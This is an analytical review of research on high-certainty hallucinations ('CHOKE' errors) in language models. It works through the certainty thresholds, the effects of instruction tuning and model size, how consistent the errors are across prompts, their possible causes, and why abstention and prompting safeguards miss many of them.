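Using equal numbers makes the test stricter, but an answer can still count as "certain" with a fairly low score. For Mistral on TriviaQA with the schoolchild's prompt, the threshold for first-token probability was 0.5. Just above that threshold, even a perfectly calibrated model would get nearly half of its answers wrong. The paper's examples of certain errors include three from base models, with probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, and three from instruction-tuned models, with probabilities between 0.89 and 0.99. All six have low semantic entropy, so the evidence that the base models were certain comes mainly from the repeated samples.

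In the example with a probability of 0.31, the question is "what is the measure of the number of different species present in an area?" The reference answer is "biodiversity", and Gemma answered "species richness". Ecologists use "species richness" to mean the number of species in an area, so the answer counted as a hallucination is better than the reference. The answer to the *Lost in Space* question is also defensible, which makes two of the paper's six examples.

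Mislabelled answers are a bigger concern here than in the count of errors despite knowledge, because right answers tend to have high certainty scores. An answer that is right but marked wrong is therefore more likely than a real error to be counted as a CHOKE error. Before measuring certainty, the researchers filtered out answers worded similarly to the reference answer, but this doesn't remove a correct answer that differs from the reference because the question has two good answers.

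### The share of errors that pass as certain

With these scores and thresholds, Simhi and colleagues classed between 9% and 43% of errors made despite knowledge as certain. The table shows results for three of the six models in the main comparison. Each figure is an average over seven groups of realistic prompts.

| Score | Dataset | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | Gemma-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
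| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

The two first-token scores overlap heavily and, as expected, their results never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points in this table. Semantic entropy is a more independent check, and under it Mistral's share of high-certainty errors on Natural Questions is roughly half as large. Some errors that look certain at the first token evidently look less certain when the model answers repeatedly. The lowest share in the table is still 11%, so high-certainty errors remain under every score.

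The results also vary with the prompt. For Gemma-Instruct on TriviaQA, the share of certain errors, measured by first-token probability, averages 24.8% with a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Lightly rewording a single prompt mattered less. When GPT-4o rewrote the schoolchild's message, Mistral's scores on Natural Questions followed much the same pattern as before. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of errors that counted as certain under semantic entropy, because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike.

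### From shares to counts

A share of 40% sounds alarming, but it is a share of errors, and models get most known questions right. With the realistic prompts, Mistral missed 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 9.2% of the Natural Questions items. Per 1,000 known questions, first-token probability gives roughly these counts:

| Per 1,000 known questions (Mistral) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
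|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 951 | 908 |
| Errors | 49 | 92 |
| Errors that count as certain | 9 | 36 |

These counts are approximate because they combine rates from different sets of prompts. The error rates come from ten of the 56 realistic prompts, while the shares counted as certain come from all 56. Those shares also come from a larger pool of questions and exclude the doubtful cases that the filters removed. When certainty is measured by semantic entropy, the counts of errors made with certainty fall to about 5 and 18.

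Grading mistakes could substantially change counts this small. Based on the hand check of forty answers, up to 13% of the answers marked wrong could still be right, or about six of the 49 on TriviaQA. If all six scored as certain, they would make up most of the nine CHOKE errors. That is an extreme case, and the filters should have removed some of these answers, but the TriviaQA count is less reliable than the one for Natural Questions.

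The threshold formula guarantees that most certain answers to known questions are right. A threshold below every score would class every answer as certain, whether right or wrong. The best threshold must do at least as well, so with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it can't class a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones as certain. If 17.6% of Mistral's TriviaQA errors are certain, at least 17.6% of its right answers must be too. The certain answers then include at least 167 right ones and nine wrong ones, so at least about 95% of them are right. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives a minimum of about 91%.

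These are minimum figures. If 60% of right answers counted as certain, for example, the proportions would be about 98% and 94%. In the researchers' plots, right answers score higher than wrong ones at every threshold, although many right answers also have low scores.

So a high score makes an answer to a known question more likely to be right, but a user doesn't know which questions the model would pass in the knowledge test. Mistral never gave the right answer to 64% of the Natural Questions items, and some of its wrong answers to those questions may be certain as well. The experiments did not measure how many, so we can't work out what share of all the model's certain answers are wrong, which matters most to anyone who relies on the score.

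### Instruction tuning

Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated than base models. Their main evidence comes from comparing first-token probabilities in the two versions of Mistral. About 20% of the base model's errors have a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors are at 0.9 or higher. A company that kept the base model's threshold of 0.5 for the instruction-tuned model would let through more errors.

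The comparison changes when each model has its own threshold. On TriviaQA, the certain share is higher for Mistral-Instruct than for Mistral by all three scores. On Natural Questions, it is higher for Mistral-Instruct only by semantic entropy (31.2%, compared with 20.0% for Mistral). It is lower by first-token probability (28.7%, compared with 39.6%) and by the gap (27.2%, compared with 42.1%). Training may have raised the scores of right and wrong answers together, in which case a higher threshold can offset much of the change.

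The 20% figure does not by itself show poor calibration either. With the schoolchild's prompt, Mistral-Instruct missed about 75 of every 1,000 known TriviaQA questions. If a fifth of those errors scored 0.9 or higher, that is 15 wrong answers. Right answers score higher than wrong ones at every threshold, so at least a fifth of the 925 right answers, or 185, also scored 0.9 or higher. Therefore at most 7.5% of the answers scoring that high were wrong (15 of 200), and a well-calibrated model could be wrong on up to 10% of them. A proper test would also have to include the questions the model doesn't know, where most of its errors occur.

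There is a stronger reason to worry about instruction tuning, which is that the tuned models make more errors. The counts in the first CHOKE paper give these error rates on known questions with the schoolchild's prompt, after filtering:

| Model | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.1% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama | 3.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
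| Mistral | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.9% |

After instruction tuning, all three models wrongly answer questions they know the answer to about 1.5 to 2.5 times as often. On Natural Questions, a smaller share of the tuned models' errors are high-certainty, but the increase in errors cancels this out. When certainty is measured by first-token probability, Mistral makes about 42 high-certainty errors per 1,000 known questions with this prompt, and Mistral-Instruct makes about 49. By semantic entropy, the numbers are about 21 and 53. On TriviaQA, the tuned version makes more high-certainty errors by every score.

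Part of the increase may come from how the researchers ran the experiment. The tuned models got their questions as a conversation and sometimes added extra words around the answer or gave no answer. A right answer that came after the ten-token limit would have counted as an error. The filters removed some of these cases but probably not all. The results support the claim that instruction-tuned models make a larger number of certain errors, at least for Mistral, but they are weaker evidence that a larger share of such a model's errors are certain.

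### Model size

To see whether larger models avoid the problem, Simhi and colleagues repeated the measurements with Gemma-2-27B, which has three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-9B. On both datasets, the larger model's errors were about as certain as the smaller model's, and in places slightly more so. In the first CHOKE paper, they suggest that the problem may become more pronounced as models grow, but a small difference between two models from one family is weak evidence for a trend.

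The comparison shows how certain the errors are, but not how many there are. A larger model usually knows more facts. If it also misses fewer of the facts it knows, it could make fewer certain errors even if the same share of its errors were certain.

Studies of semantic entropy cover a wider range of model sizes. Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well at every size, with AUROC values between 0.78 and 0.81. Kuhn and colleagues had found that it improved steadily with size in an older family of models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. Neither study isolated errors on questions the model could otherwise answer. Their results don't indicate that certainty becomes a worse guide as models grow, or that size alone will solve the problem.

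Gemma-2-27B, released in 2024, is the largest model in either CHOKE study. The shares of 9% to 43% therefore describe small open models of that period, not the much more capable systems people use now.

### When a model may decline to answer

Many evaluations of newer models allow "I don't know" as a response and count how often the models give a wrong answer instead. The resulting hallucination rates can't be compared directly with CHOKE rates. These evaluations usually include every question in a dataset, so most of the wrong answers may come from missing knowledge. They also measure whether the model answered, which is closer to stated confidence than to a computed score. A model can decline to answer when one answer has a high probability, or answer when several are about equally likely.

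The rates also use different denominators. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, declines 200 and gets 100 wrong, its rate of wrong answers is 10% of all questions but 33% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Calculating a CHOKE rate also requires knowing how many of the 100 errors were on questions the model could have answered in a plainer format, and how many had a high certainty score.

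The CHOKE experiments fall between forcing an answer and allowing a refusal. Each prompt included a sample question with its answer, which encourages the model to answer too, and in the Alice and Bob story guessing is better than leaving a blank. But most of the realistic prompts include an instruction not to speculate or include anything the model is unsure about. The filters then removed replies such as "none" and "n/a", so the certain errors are cases in which the model gave an answer. An instruction to leave out doubtful information is also unlikely to prevent an error that the model makes with little sign of doubt.

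## Whether these errors are a distinct kind and what may cause them

Finding wrong answers above a certainty threshold is weak evidence by itself that they are a distinct kind of error, because any imperfect score will put some errors there. CHOKE errors could simply be cases where the score happened to fail.

Simhi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that many of the same questions produce high-certainty errors with different prompts, which would rarely happen by chance. The February 2025 version of the CHOKE paper called these errors "distinctive enough to be singled out". The evidence fits that wording better than the stronger claim in the published version, which calls them "fundamentally distinct from other hallucinations".

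### Repeating the measurement with another prompt

If errors get high certainty scores by chance, a new prompt should produce a largely different set of certain errors. Simhi and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between the certain errors a model made with each of two prompts. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they drew a random set of the same size for each prompt from all the known questions the model had missed with that prompt, then measured the overlap between the two random sets. They repeated this 10,000 times.

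As an invented example, suppose a model makes 1,000 errors with each of two prompts, 400 of them on the same questions, and 200 of each 1,000 count as certain. If those 200 were picked at random from each set of errors, the two groups would share about 16 questions, a similarity of 4%. If they share 80 questions, their similarity is 25%.

The table gives the results for Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability. The first two columns of figures are averages over all pairs of the seven groups of realistic prompts. The last two come from a stricter test that used only errors the model made with both the schoolchild's message and the Alice and Bob story.

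| Model | All errors, random sets | All errors, certain sets | Shared errors, random sets | Shared errors, certain sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.1% | 25.7% | 9.6% | 50.7% |
| Mistral | 13.6% | 40.6% | 24.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma | 5.7% | 27.8% | 13.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-Instruct | 8.6% | 25.8% | 22.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.3% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 9.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 54.5% |

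In all six models, the certain errors overlapped statistically significantly more than the random sets (p < 0.008). If the two sets are equally large, Llama's similarity of 25.7% means that about 41% of its certain errors with one prompt are also certain errors with the other, compared with about 10% for random sets. For Mistral, the figures are 58% and 24%.

The overlap is smaller when semantic entropy measures certainty. The similarities then range from 13.0% to 26.7%, still well above the 4.3% to 10.2% for random sets. Only between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that count as certain with one prompt also count as certain with the other.

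Some of the prompts are also very similar, and two ask for help with a "tricky" question in almost the same words. A model will give similar scores after similar prompts, which may be one reason the results vary so much between pairs, with standard deviations of up to 17 percentage points. The first CHOKE paper compared only the schoolchild's message and the Alice and Bob story, which have little in common. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues found a similarity of 21.2% for Llama when they measured certainty by first-token probability, and 7.1% when they used semantic entropy. The random sets gave 4.4% and 3.0%. A similarity of 7.1% means only about one certain error in eight recurred with the other prompt.

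### Errors that occur with both prompts

The main test mixes two effects. The model may be more likely to repeat errors it made with certainty, however certain it is the second time, or it may tend to stay certain when it repeats an error. In the invented example, suppose all 200 certain errors with each prompt were among the 400 questions the model missed both times. Two random sets of 200 drawn from those 400 would share about 100 questions, a similarity of 33%, even if certainty with one prompt were unrelated to certainty with the other.

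The stricter test in the table isolates the second effect because it compares certain and random sets only among the shared errors. For Mistral, the random similarity of 24.7% implies that about 40% of the shared errors counted as certain. The actual similarity of 72.6% implies that a shared error that was certain with one prompt was also certain with the other about 84% of the time. For Llama, the same calculation gives 17% and 67%. Semantic entropy again shows a weaker effect, with 20% and 45% for Mistral.

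These results rule out random noise as the explanation. A model's certainty in a wrong answer depends largely on the question and persists across prompts. However, the similarity measures overlap in questions, so it doesn't show how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

### A separate kind or the top of a scale

The top twenty pupils in one maths exam will overlap with the top twenty in the next far more than a random group would, even though marks vary continuously across the class. The CHOKE results could arise in the same way. If each question tends to produce a particular level of certainty, the errors made with high certainty will be much the same with every prompt, even if they are not a distinct kind of error.

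Simhi and colleagues did a further check that bears on this. They repeated the comparison between the schoolchild's message and the Alice and Bob story using the model's least certain errors. On Natural Questions, they found these similarities by first-token probability:

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | CHOKE errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.4% | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| Mistral | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
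| Gemma | 5.7% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama-Instruct | 7.3% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 11.1% | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 7.6% | 18.5% | 31.7% |

The least certain errors also overlap across prompts more than chance would produce, and in the base models they overlap almost as much as the CHOKE errors do. This would be expected if certainty were a stable trait of each question, and it weakens the case that consistency across prompts sets CHOKE errors apart.

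The instruction-tuned models give more support to the idea that CHOKE errors are a distinct kind, since these errors overlap between the two prompts roughly 1.7 to 2 times as much as the models' least certain errors. But this difference could also arise if the errors differed only in their degree of certainty. When a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, a new prompt has to change the model's output a great deal before the right answer becomes more probable. A wrong answer at 0.3 can lose its lead after a small change, so uncertain errors are more likely to disappear with the second prompt.

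Faulty reference answers would also produce consistent results, because a model is likely to give a good answer such as "species richness" confidently after any prompt. Simhi and colleagues could check how much this matters by having people grade the confident errors that recur across prompts, then repeating the test without the defensible answers.

The researchers also found that the first token of a CHOKE error is shorter on average than that of a low-certainty error, across models, datasets, prompts and measures of certainty. They do not know why. Short tokens can begin many different answers, which would inflate a certainty score based on the first token, but this wouldn't directly explain why the same difference appears with semantic entropy. A difference in averages is also compatible with a continuous scale, so it doesn't show that CHOKE errors are a distinct kind.

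A better test would divide the errors into narrow bands of certainty and measure another property in each, such as how often the errors recur or how often an instruction to be factual corrects them. A smooth change would point to a continuum, while a sudden jump near the threshold would suggest that a different kind of error begins there. Researchers could also compare CHOKE errors with equally certain errors on questions the model has never answered correctly, to see whether having the knowledge makes a difference. The strongest evidence for a separate kind would be a mechanism inside the model that produces high-certainty errors but plays no part in hesitant ones.

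Whether CHOKE errors are a distinct kind affects how much a better certainty score could help. If they are simply the most confident errors on a continuous scale, improved scores should gradually catch more of them. If they come from a separate mechanism that leaves the model's output looking the same as it does for a right answer, no score based on that output will catch them.

### Falsehoods learned in training

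In the HACK paper, Simhi and colleagues call for research into the causes of CHOKE errors. Other researchers have proposed several explanations for hallucinations in general, but none of the studies discussed below tested its explanation on CHOKE errors. A good explanation would have to account for both the model's certainty in the wrong answer and its ability to give the right one when asked plainly.

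Simhi and colleagues suggest that the confident hallucinations reported in earlier work, such as *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, may occur because the model learned something false. The knowledge test is meant to exclude models that learned only the falsehood.

However, a model may have learned both the truth and the falsehood. It can get all six answers right in the knowledge test while still assigning a non-negligible probability to the false answer, and a change of prompt may be enough to make it give that answer. To test this, researchers could measure the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer in the plain format. For models with public training data, they could also search that data for the false claim.

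### Rewards for guessing

Hallucinations may also result from the way developers train and test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors. If a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, statistical pressure in pretraining will lead it to produce some of the false ones. The problem persists, they argue, because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and developers optimise their models to do well on those tests.

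The incentive is easy to calculate. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from answering and none from declining. It should therefore always guess. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

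If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if the penalty is three points, only when it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues want researchers to change how existing benchmarks are scored rather than add more hallucination tests.

Rewards for guessing explain why a model answers even when its confidence is low, but they are less helpful for explaining CHOKE errors. If a model treats a probability of 0.99 as its chance of being right, it will answer unless the penalty for a mistake is more than 99 points. Rewards for guessing also don't explain why a few extra sentences make a model get a question wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly. They might still contribute to the problem if training that discourages "I don't know" also teaches a model to put more of its probability on a single answer.

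The first CHOKE paper contains some indirect evidence about guessing. The Alice and Bob story includes the advice that a guess is better than a blank, which the schoolchild's message lacks. Calculated from Simhi and colleagues' counts, the error rate on known questions was higher with the story than with the message in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The increases were at most 1.7 percentage points in the base models. On Natural Questions, the rate rose from 9.5% to 14.0% for Gemma-Instruct and from 14.8% to 19.5% for Llama-Instruct. The story also has spelling mistakes and casts the model as the weaker student, so permission to guess may not explain the increases. The counts also include uncertain errors, where one would expect such permission to matter most.

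### Failed recall

A model might also have the fact but fail to retrieve it. Simhi and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, that a model can answer a question correctly when it is worded one way and wrongly when it is worded another.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and a mechanism called attention carries information to each token from the ones before it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step account of factual recall from earlier research, which helps show where recall might fail. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers gather what the model has learned about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle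 layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers pick out the birthplace.

If too little information about Obama reaches the last token, the model should spread its probability over many cities. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern in errors that depended only weakly on the subject of the question. Failed recall therefore explains how a model can miss an answer it has stored, but errors of this kind should come with low certainty. The HACK paper similarly attributes uncertain errors to failed retrieval, and certain ones to an unexplained mismatch between the model's stored knowledge and its output.

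Sometimes a model gives the right answer an appreciable probability but outputs a different one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* counted such cases in models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that they made up a steadily larger share of hallucinations as model size increased. This share could rise even if larger models make no more of these errors, because larger models store more facts and so make fewer errors from missing knowledge. These errors differ from the clearest CHOKE cases, in which the right answer has almost no probability left.

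### A strong association with the wrong answer

In several published CHOKE errors, the wrong answer is closely associated with the subject of the question, as J.K. Rowling is with Harry Potter. When asked "who wrote the song it's the climb?", Llama switched from "alexander", the surname of one of the song's writers, to "Miley Cyrus", who made it famous. The model seems to have produced the name it most strongly associates with the song and ignored the word "wrote".

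Cheang and colleagues studied errors of this type. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, based on facts from the public database Wikidata, and recorded each model's most likely answer. They then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \quad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

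Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of answer $i$ before and after the change. The divergence is zero if the change doesn't affect these probabilities. When a wrong answer had a higher divergence than the average correct answer, Cheang and colleagues called it an associated hallucination, because the model had relied heavily on the subject to produce it. They called the other errors unassociated. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated, compared with 14% of Mistral's.

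Inside the models, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Disrupting each of the three steps of recall in turn had a similar effect on associated errors and correct answers, and a much smaller effect on unassociated errors. The output probabilities for associated errors were also about as concentrated as those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and carry little information about whether what it recalls is true.

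This makes associated errors difficult to detect. In Llama, the probability of the answer token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but for associated errors the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The best classifier that used internal activations scored 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Training the model to refuse had a similar limitation. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

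Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, where the model was also right more often. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, the model answered 52% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. For the least-read subjects, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%.

Part of the resemblance to correct answers comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They acknowledge that a test based on blocking attention to the subject will select errors in which that attention matters, and they cite their other interventions as independent support. The test also favours answers given with high certainty, because blocking attention can change a concentrated distribution more than a spread-out one. Suppose that blocking attention to the subject leaves the model equally likely to name any of ten cities. If the model had first given Chicago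 a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly among the other nine, the divergence is 0.37. If it had given Chicago 0.3, the divergence is only 0.03. Errors that pass the test will tend to have high certainty for this reason alone, so it is not surprising that certainty fails to separate them from correct answers.

The association theory explains the certainty of CHOKE errors well, but it is less able to explain why the same model names Scholastic when asked plainly, since it associates Harry Potter with Rowling just as strongly then. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models knew the facts, so some of their associated errors may concern facts the models never learned.

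Combining this theory with failed recall would explain both facts. With the plain prompt, the model uses both the subject, "Harry Potter", and the relation, "published". If the added text weakens the influence of "published" but not of the subject, the model gives the answer most strongly associated with "Harry Potter", with high certainty. Researchers could test this on existing CHOKE errors by blocking attention to "published" in the plain prompt and checking whether the model answers "J.K. Rowling". They could also measure whether the model pays less attention to that word after the schoolchild's message.

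*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models often lack the internal information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. It cites the CHOKE work, the poor performance of truthfulness classifiers on new kinds of data, and research in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations. The CHOKE experiments support this view only weakly, because they measured certainty from the models' outputs, which can look the same for right and wrong answers even if the internal activations differ. The models could also answer each of these questions correctly after a different prompt, so the information was somewhere in their parameters. It may still have been missing from the activations when the models answered wrongly, but output probabilities cannot show whether it was.

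## Why abstention, resampling and prompting catch fewer of these errors

If a wrong answer can look just like a right one in the model's output, safeguards that examine only the output should miss many CHOKE errors. Simhi and colleagues tested four such safeguards in the HACK paper. Two draw several answers and withhold the result if the answers vary too much, and the other two change the prompt.

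### How each method decides

In the sampling method, the software draws several answers to the same prompt and counts how many are distinct. With $|S|$ answers, of which $|U|$ are distinct, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|U|}{|S|}$$

Simhi and colleagues' "uncertainty score" rises with agreement between answers. Ten identical answers score 0.9 and ten different ones score 0, so the software should withhold the answer when the score is low. Anyone who took the name literally would withhold the most consistent answers instead.

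The score also ignores how often each answer appears. A model that answers the Java Trench question with "Pacific" nine times and "Indian" once scores 0.8, the same as if it had given each answer five times. And the method compares wordings rather than meanings, so "Pacific", "Pacific Ocean" and "the Pacific" count as three different answers.

Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers:

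$$PE \approx -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(l_i \mid x)$$

Here $L$ is the number of samples and $p(l_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the $i$-th answer given the prompt $x$. The software withholds the answer when the result is high. Unlike semantic entropy, this method does not group answers by meaning. If a model gives "Pacific" a probability of 0.5, "Pacific Ocean" 0.3 and "the Pacific" 0.2, its semantic entropy is zero because all three mean the same thing, but its predictive entropy is about 1.03. Predictive entropy can therefore catch a confident error just because the model phrases it in several ways, but the software will also withhold correct answers whose phrasing varies.

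Both methods repeat the same prompt, so any text that misled the model is still there. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, there is about a 90% chance that all ten of ten samples give that answer.

The self-reflection prompt comes from a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. After the model answers, the system asks it whether that answer is true or false, and withholds the answer if the model replies "false". Taveekitworachai and colleagues proposed null-shot prompting in 2024, which tells the model to use the information in an "Examples" section that does not exist. They found that this improved results on many tasks, so here it serves as an attempt to get a better answer rather than a test of the first one.

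### The CHOKE-Score

A safeguard can catch most errors and still miss most of the confident ones. To measure this, Simhi and colleagues calculate the share of CHOKE errors that a method catches, either by withholding the answer or by correcting it. They call it the CM-Score in the HACK paper:

$$\text{CHOKE-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$M$ is the set of errors that the method catches and $C$ is the set of CHOKE errors. In the strict version, $C$ contains only errors that count as certain by all three measures. In the flexible version, one measure is enough.

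In an invented example, a model gives 200 wrong and 200 right answers to questions it can answer correctly. A method withholds 150 of the wrong answers and lets 170 of the right ones through.

| Measure (invented example) | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 320 of 400 | 80% |
| Accuracy on errors | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| CHOKE-Score, flexible | 52 of 90 | 58% |
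| CHOKE-Score, strict | 16 of 40 | 40% |

The method catches three-quarters of all errors but only 16 of the 40 that score as certain on every measure. It catches 134 of the other 160, or 84%.

A method with a high CHOKE-Score isn't necessarily useful, since a system that withheld every answer would get a perfect score. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a system that withholds nothing can score well. With the schoolchild's prompt, Mistral gave about 27 right answers to known TriviaQA questions for every wrong one, so such a system would be 96% accurate on that mix. The fairest comparison would set each method to withhold the same share of right answers, say 10%, and compare how many CHOKE errors each caught.

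### Results for six models

Simhi and colleagues averaged results over the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, using all the realistic prompts. On Natural Questions, the two certainty-based methods had high accuracy, both overall and on errors in general, but much lower CHOKE-Scores. The prompting methods did well on some of the general measures but had the lowest CHOKE-Scores and the largest drop. Probes did better than either group. On TriviaQA, the certainty-based methods again had CHOKE-Scores below their accuracy, in both the strict and the flexible version.

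The prompting averages come from only the three instruction-tuned models, because base models are not trained to follow instructions. The averages for the other methods come from six models. Some of the gap between prompting and the other methods could therefore reflect differences between the models instead of the methods.

The strict scores may also rest on few cases. An error must count as certain by all three measures, so the strict set can't be larger than the smallest set from any one measure. For Mistral on TriviaQA, an average of 11.2% of errors counted as certain by semantic entropy. With the schoolchild's prompt the model made 691 errors, so a typical strict set would have at most about 77 errors. If a method caught 40% of those, sampling uncertainty alone would be about 11 percentage points either way. Averaging over models and prompts reduces this uncertainty, but by less than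 the number of prompts suggests, since many of the same questions lead to errors under several prompts.

In the first version of the CHOKE paper, Simhi and colleagues measured something slightly different. They took all the errors that models made despite knowing the answer and counted how many got past each of three abstention rules, based on sampling, predictive entropy and first-token probability. Sampling let the most errors through, possibly in part because its score counts answers crudely. The other two let fewer through, but still a notable share.

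Simhi and colleagues also argue that AUROC, the usual measure of certainty scores, can hide confident errors. Suppose four-fifths of a model's errors score below every right answer, and the rest have the same distribution of scores as the right answers. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which looks excellent even though the certainty scores can't distinguish a fifth of the errors from right answers.

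### Errors chosen for their certainty

These results are partly circular. CHOKE errors by definition have high certainty scores, so methods that rely on low certainty to detect errors are bound to do worse on them. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected.

The circularity is complete when certainty is measured by first-token probability. The abstention rule in the first CHOKE paper uses the same score and the same kind of threshold as the definition of a CHOKE error, so the rule misses exactly the errors that count as CHOKE errors by that measure. The share of errors it misses is therefore the share of errors that are certain.

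The HACK comparison is less circular for the certainty-based methods, because neither sampling agreement nor predictive entropy is among the scores that define CHOKE errors. But both are closely related to semantic entropy, which is one of those scores and also depends on how much repeated answers vary. Errors chosen because they score as certain on some measures are likely to score as certain on similar ones. That these methods catch fewer CHOKE errors shows that certainty is an unreliable sign of whether an answer is right, and that adding another certainty measure won't help much. It doesn't show that CHOKE errors are a different kind of hallucination.

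The poor results for prompting are more informative, because neither prompt uses a certainty score. The definition of a CHOKE error does not require a model to call its answer true when asked to reconsider it. Still, the result is not surprising, because a model that gives "J.K. Rowling" a probability of 0.99 will probably also favour "true" when asked about that answer. By then the wrong answer is part of the text the model continues, and Simhi and colleagues cite earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model builds further false claims on its first mistake. Null-shot prompting has a different problem, which is that a new prompt is less likely to change an answer with such a high probability.

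The drop could therefore come from the degree of certainty alone. To find out whether the model's knowledge also matters, researchers could run the same prompts on errors that the model makes with equal certainty because it lacks the knowledge. If self-reflection caught the same share of both kinds, the CHOKE-Score would show only that confident errors are hard to catch. Two prompts also do not represent prompting in general. The 2024 instruction to be factual corrected some errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but its effect on the most certain ones is unknown.

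A second certainty measure can catch some of the errors that the first misses. For Mistral on Natural Questions, 39.6% of errors counted as certain by first-token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy, so at least 19.6% were certain by the first measure but not the second. Adding a semantic entropy rule would therefore catch at least about half of the errors that a first-token rule lets through. On TriviaQA, the minimum is about a third. For Mistral-Instruct on Natural Questions, the averages don't guarantee any gain, because more errors counted as certain by semantic entropy than by first-token probability.

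So another measure can often catch an error that one measure rates as confident, but catching it means withholding more right answers. Simhi and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures they tried miss some errors. They also suggest that even an ideal measure could not fully capture hallucinations, but their experiments don't show this. An ideal measure might also reflect how the answer changes when the prompt changes, which none of these scores does.

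### Asking in several wordings

Semantic entropy needs about ten answers to one prompt. With the same compute, a system could generate one answer to each of ten versions of the prompt and compare them. This is a more promising way to detect CHOKE errors, because the researchers found them by changing the prompt.

The overlap figures that Simhi and colleagues published for the schoolchild's message and the Alice and Bob story can be used to estimate how often a second prompt would help. When certainty is measured by first-token probability, Llama's similarity of 21.2% on Natural Questions means that about 35% of its CHOKE errors with one prompt were also CHOKE errors with the other. Among questions it missed with both prompts, the share was about 67%. So for about 52% of its CHOKE errors with one prompt (35% divided by 67%), Llama also missed the question with the other, whether or not it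 was certain the second time.

The same calculation gives these results for all six models:

| CHOKE errors on questions also missed with the other prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67% | 52% |
| Mistral | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma | 64% | 59% |
| Llama-Instruct | 61% | 60% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 73% | 72% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 75% | 68% |

A second prompt would therefore expose roughly a quarter to a half of CHOKE errors. In those cases, the model either gave the right answer the second time or gave a reply that the filters removed. The true figure could be higher, because a model may give two different wrong answers, and a system that compared them would detect the mismatch. The estimates assume that both comparisons used the same sets of CHOKE errors.

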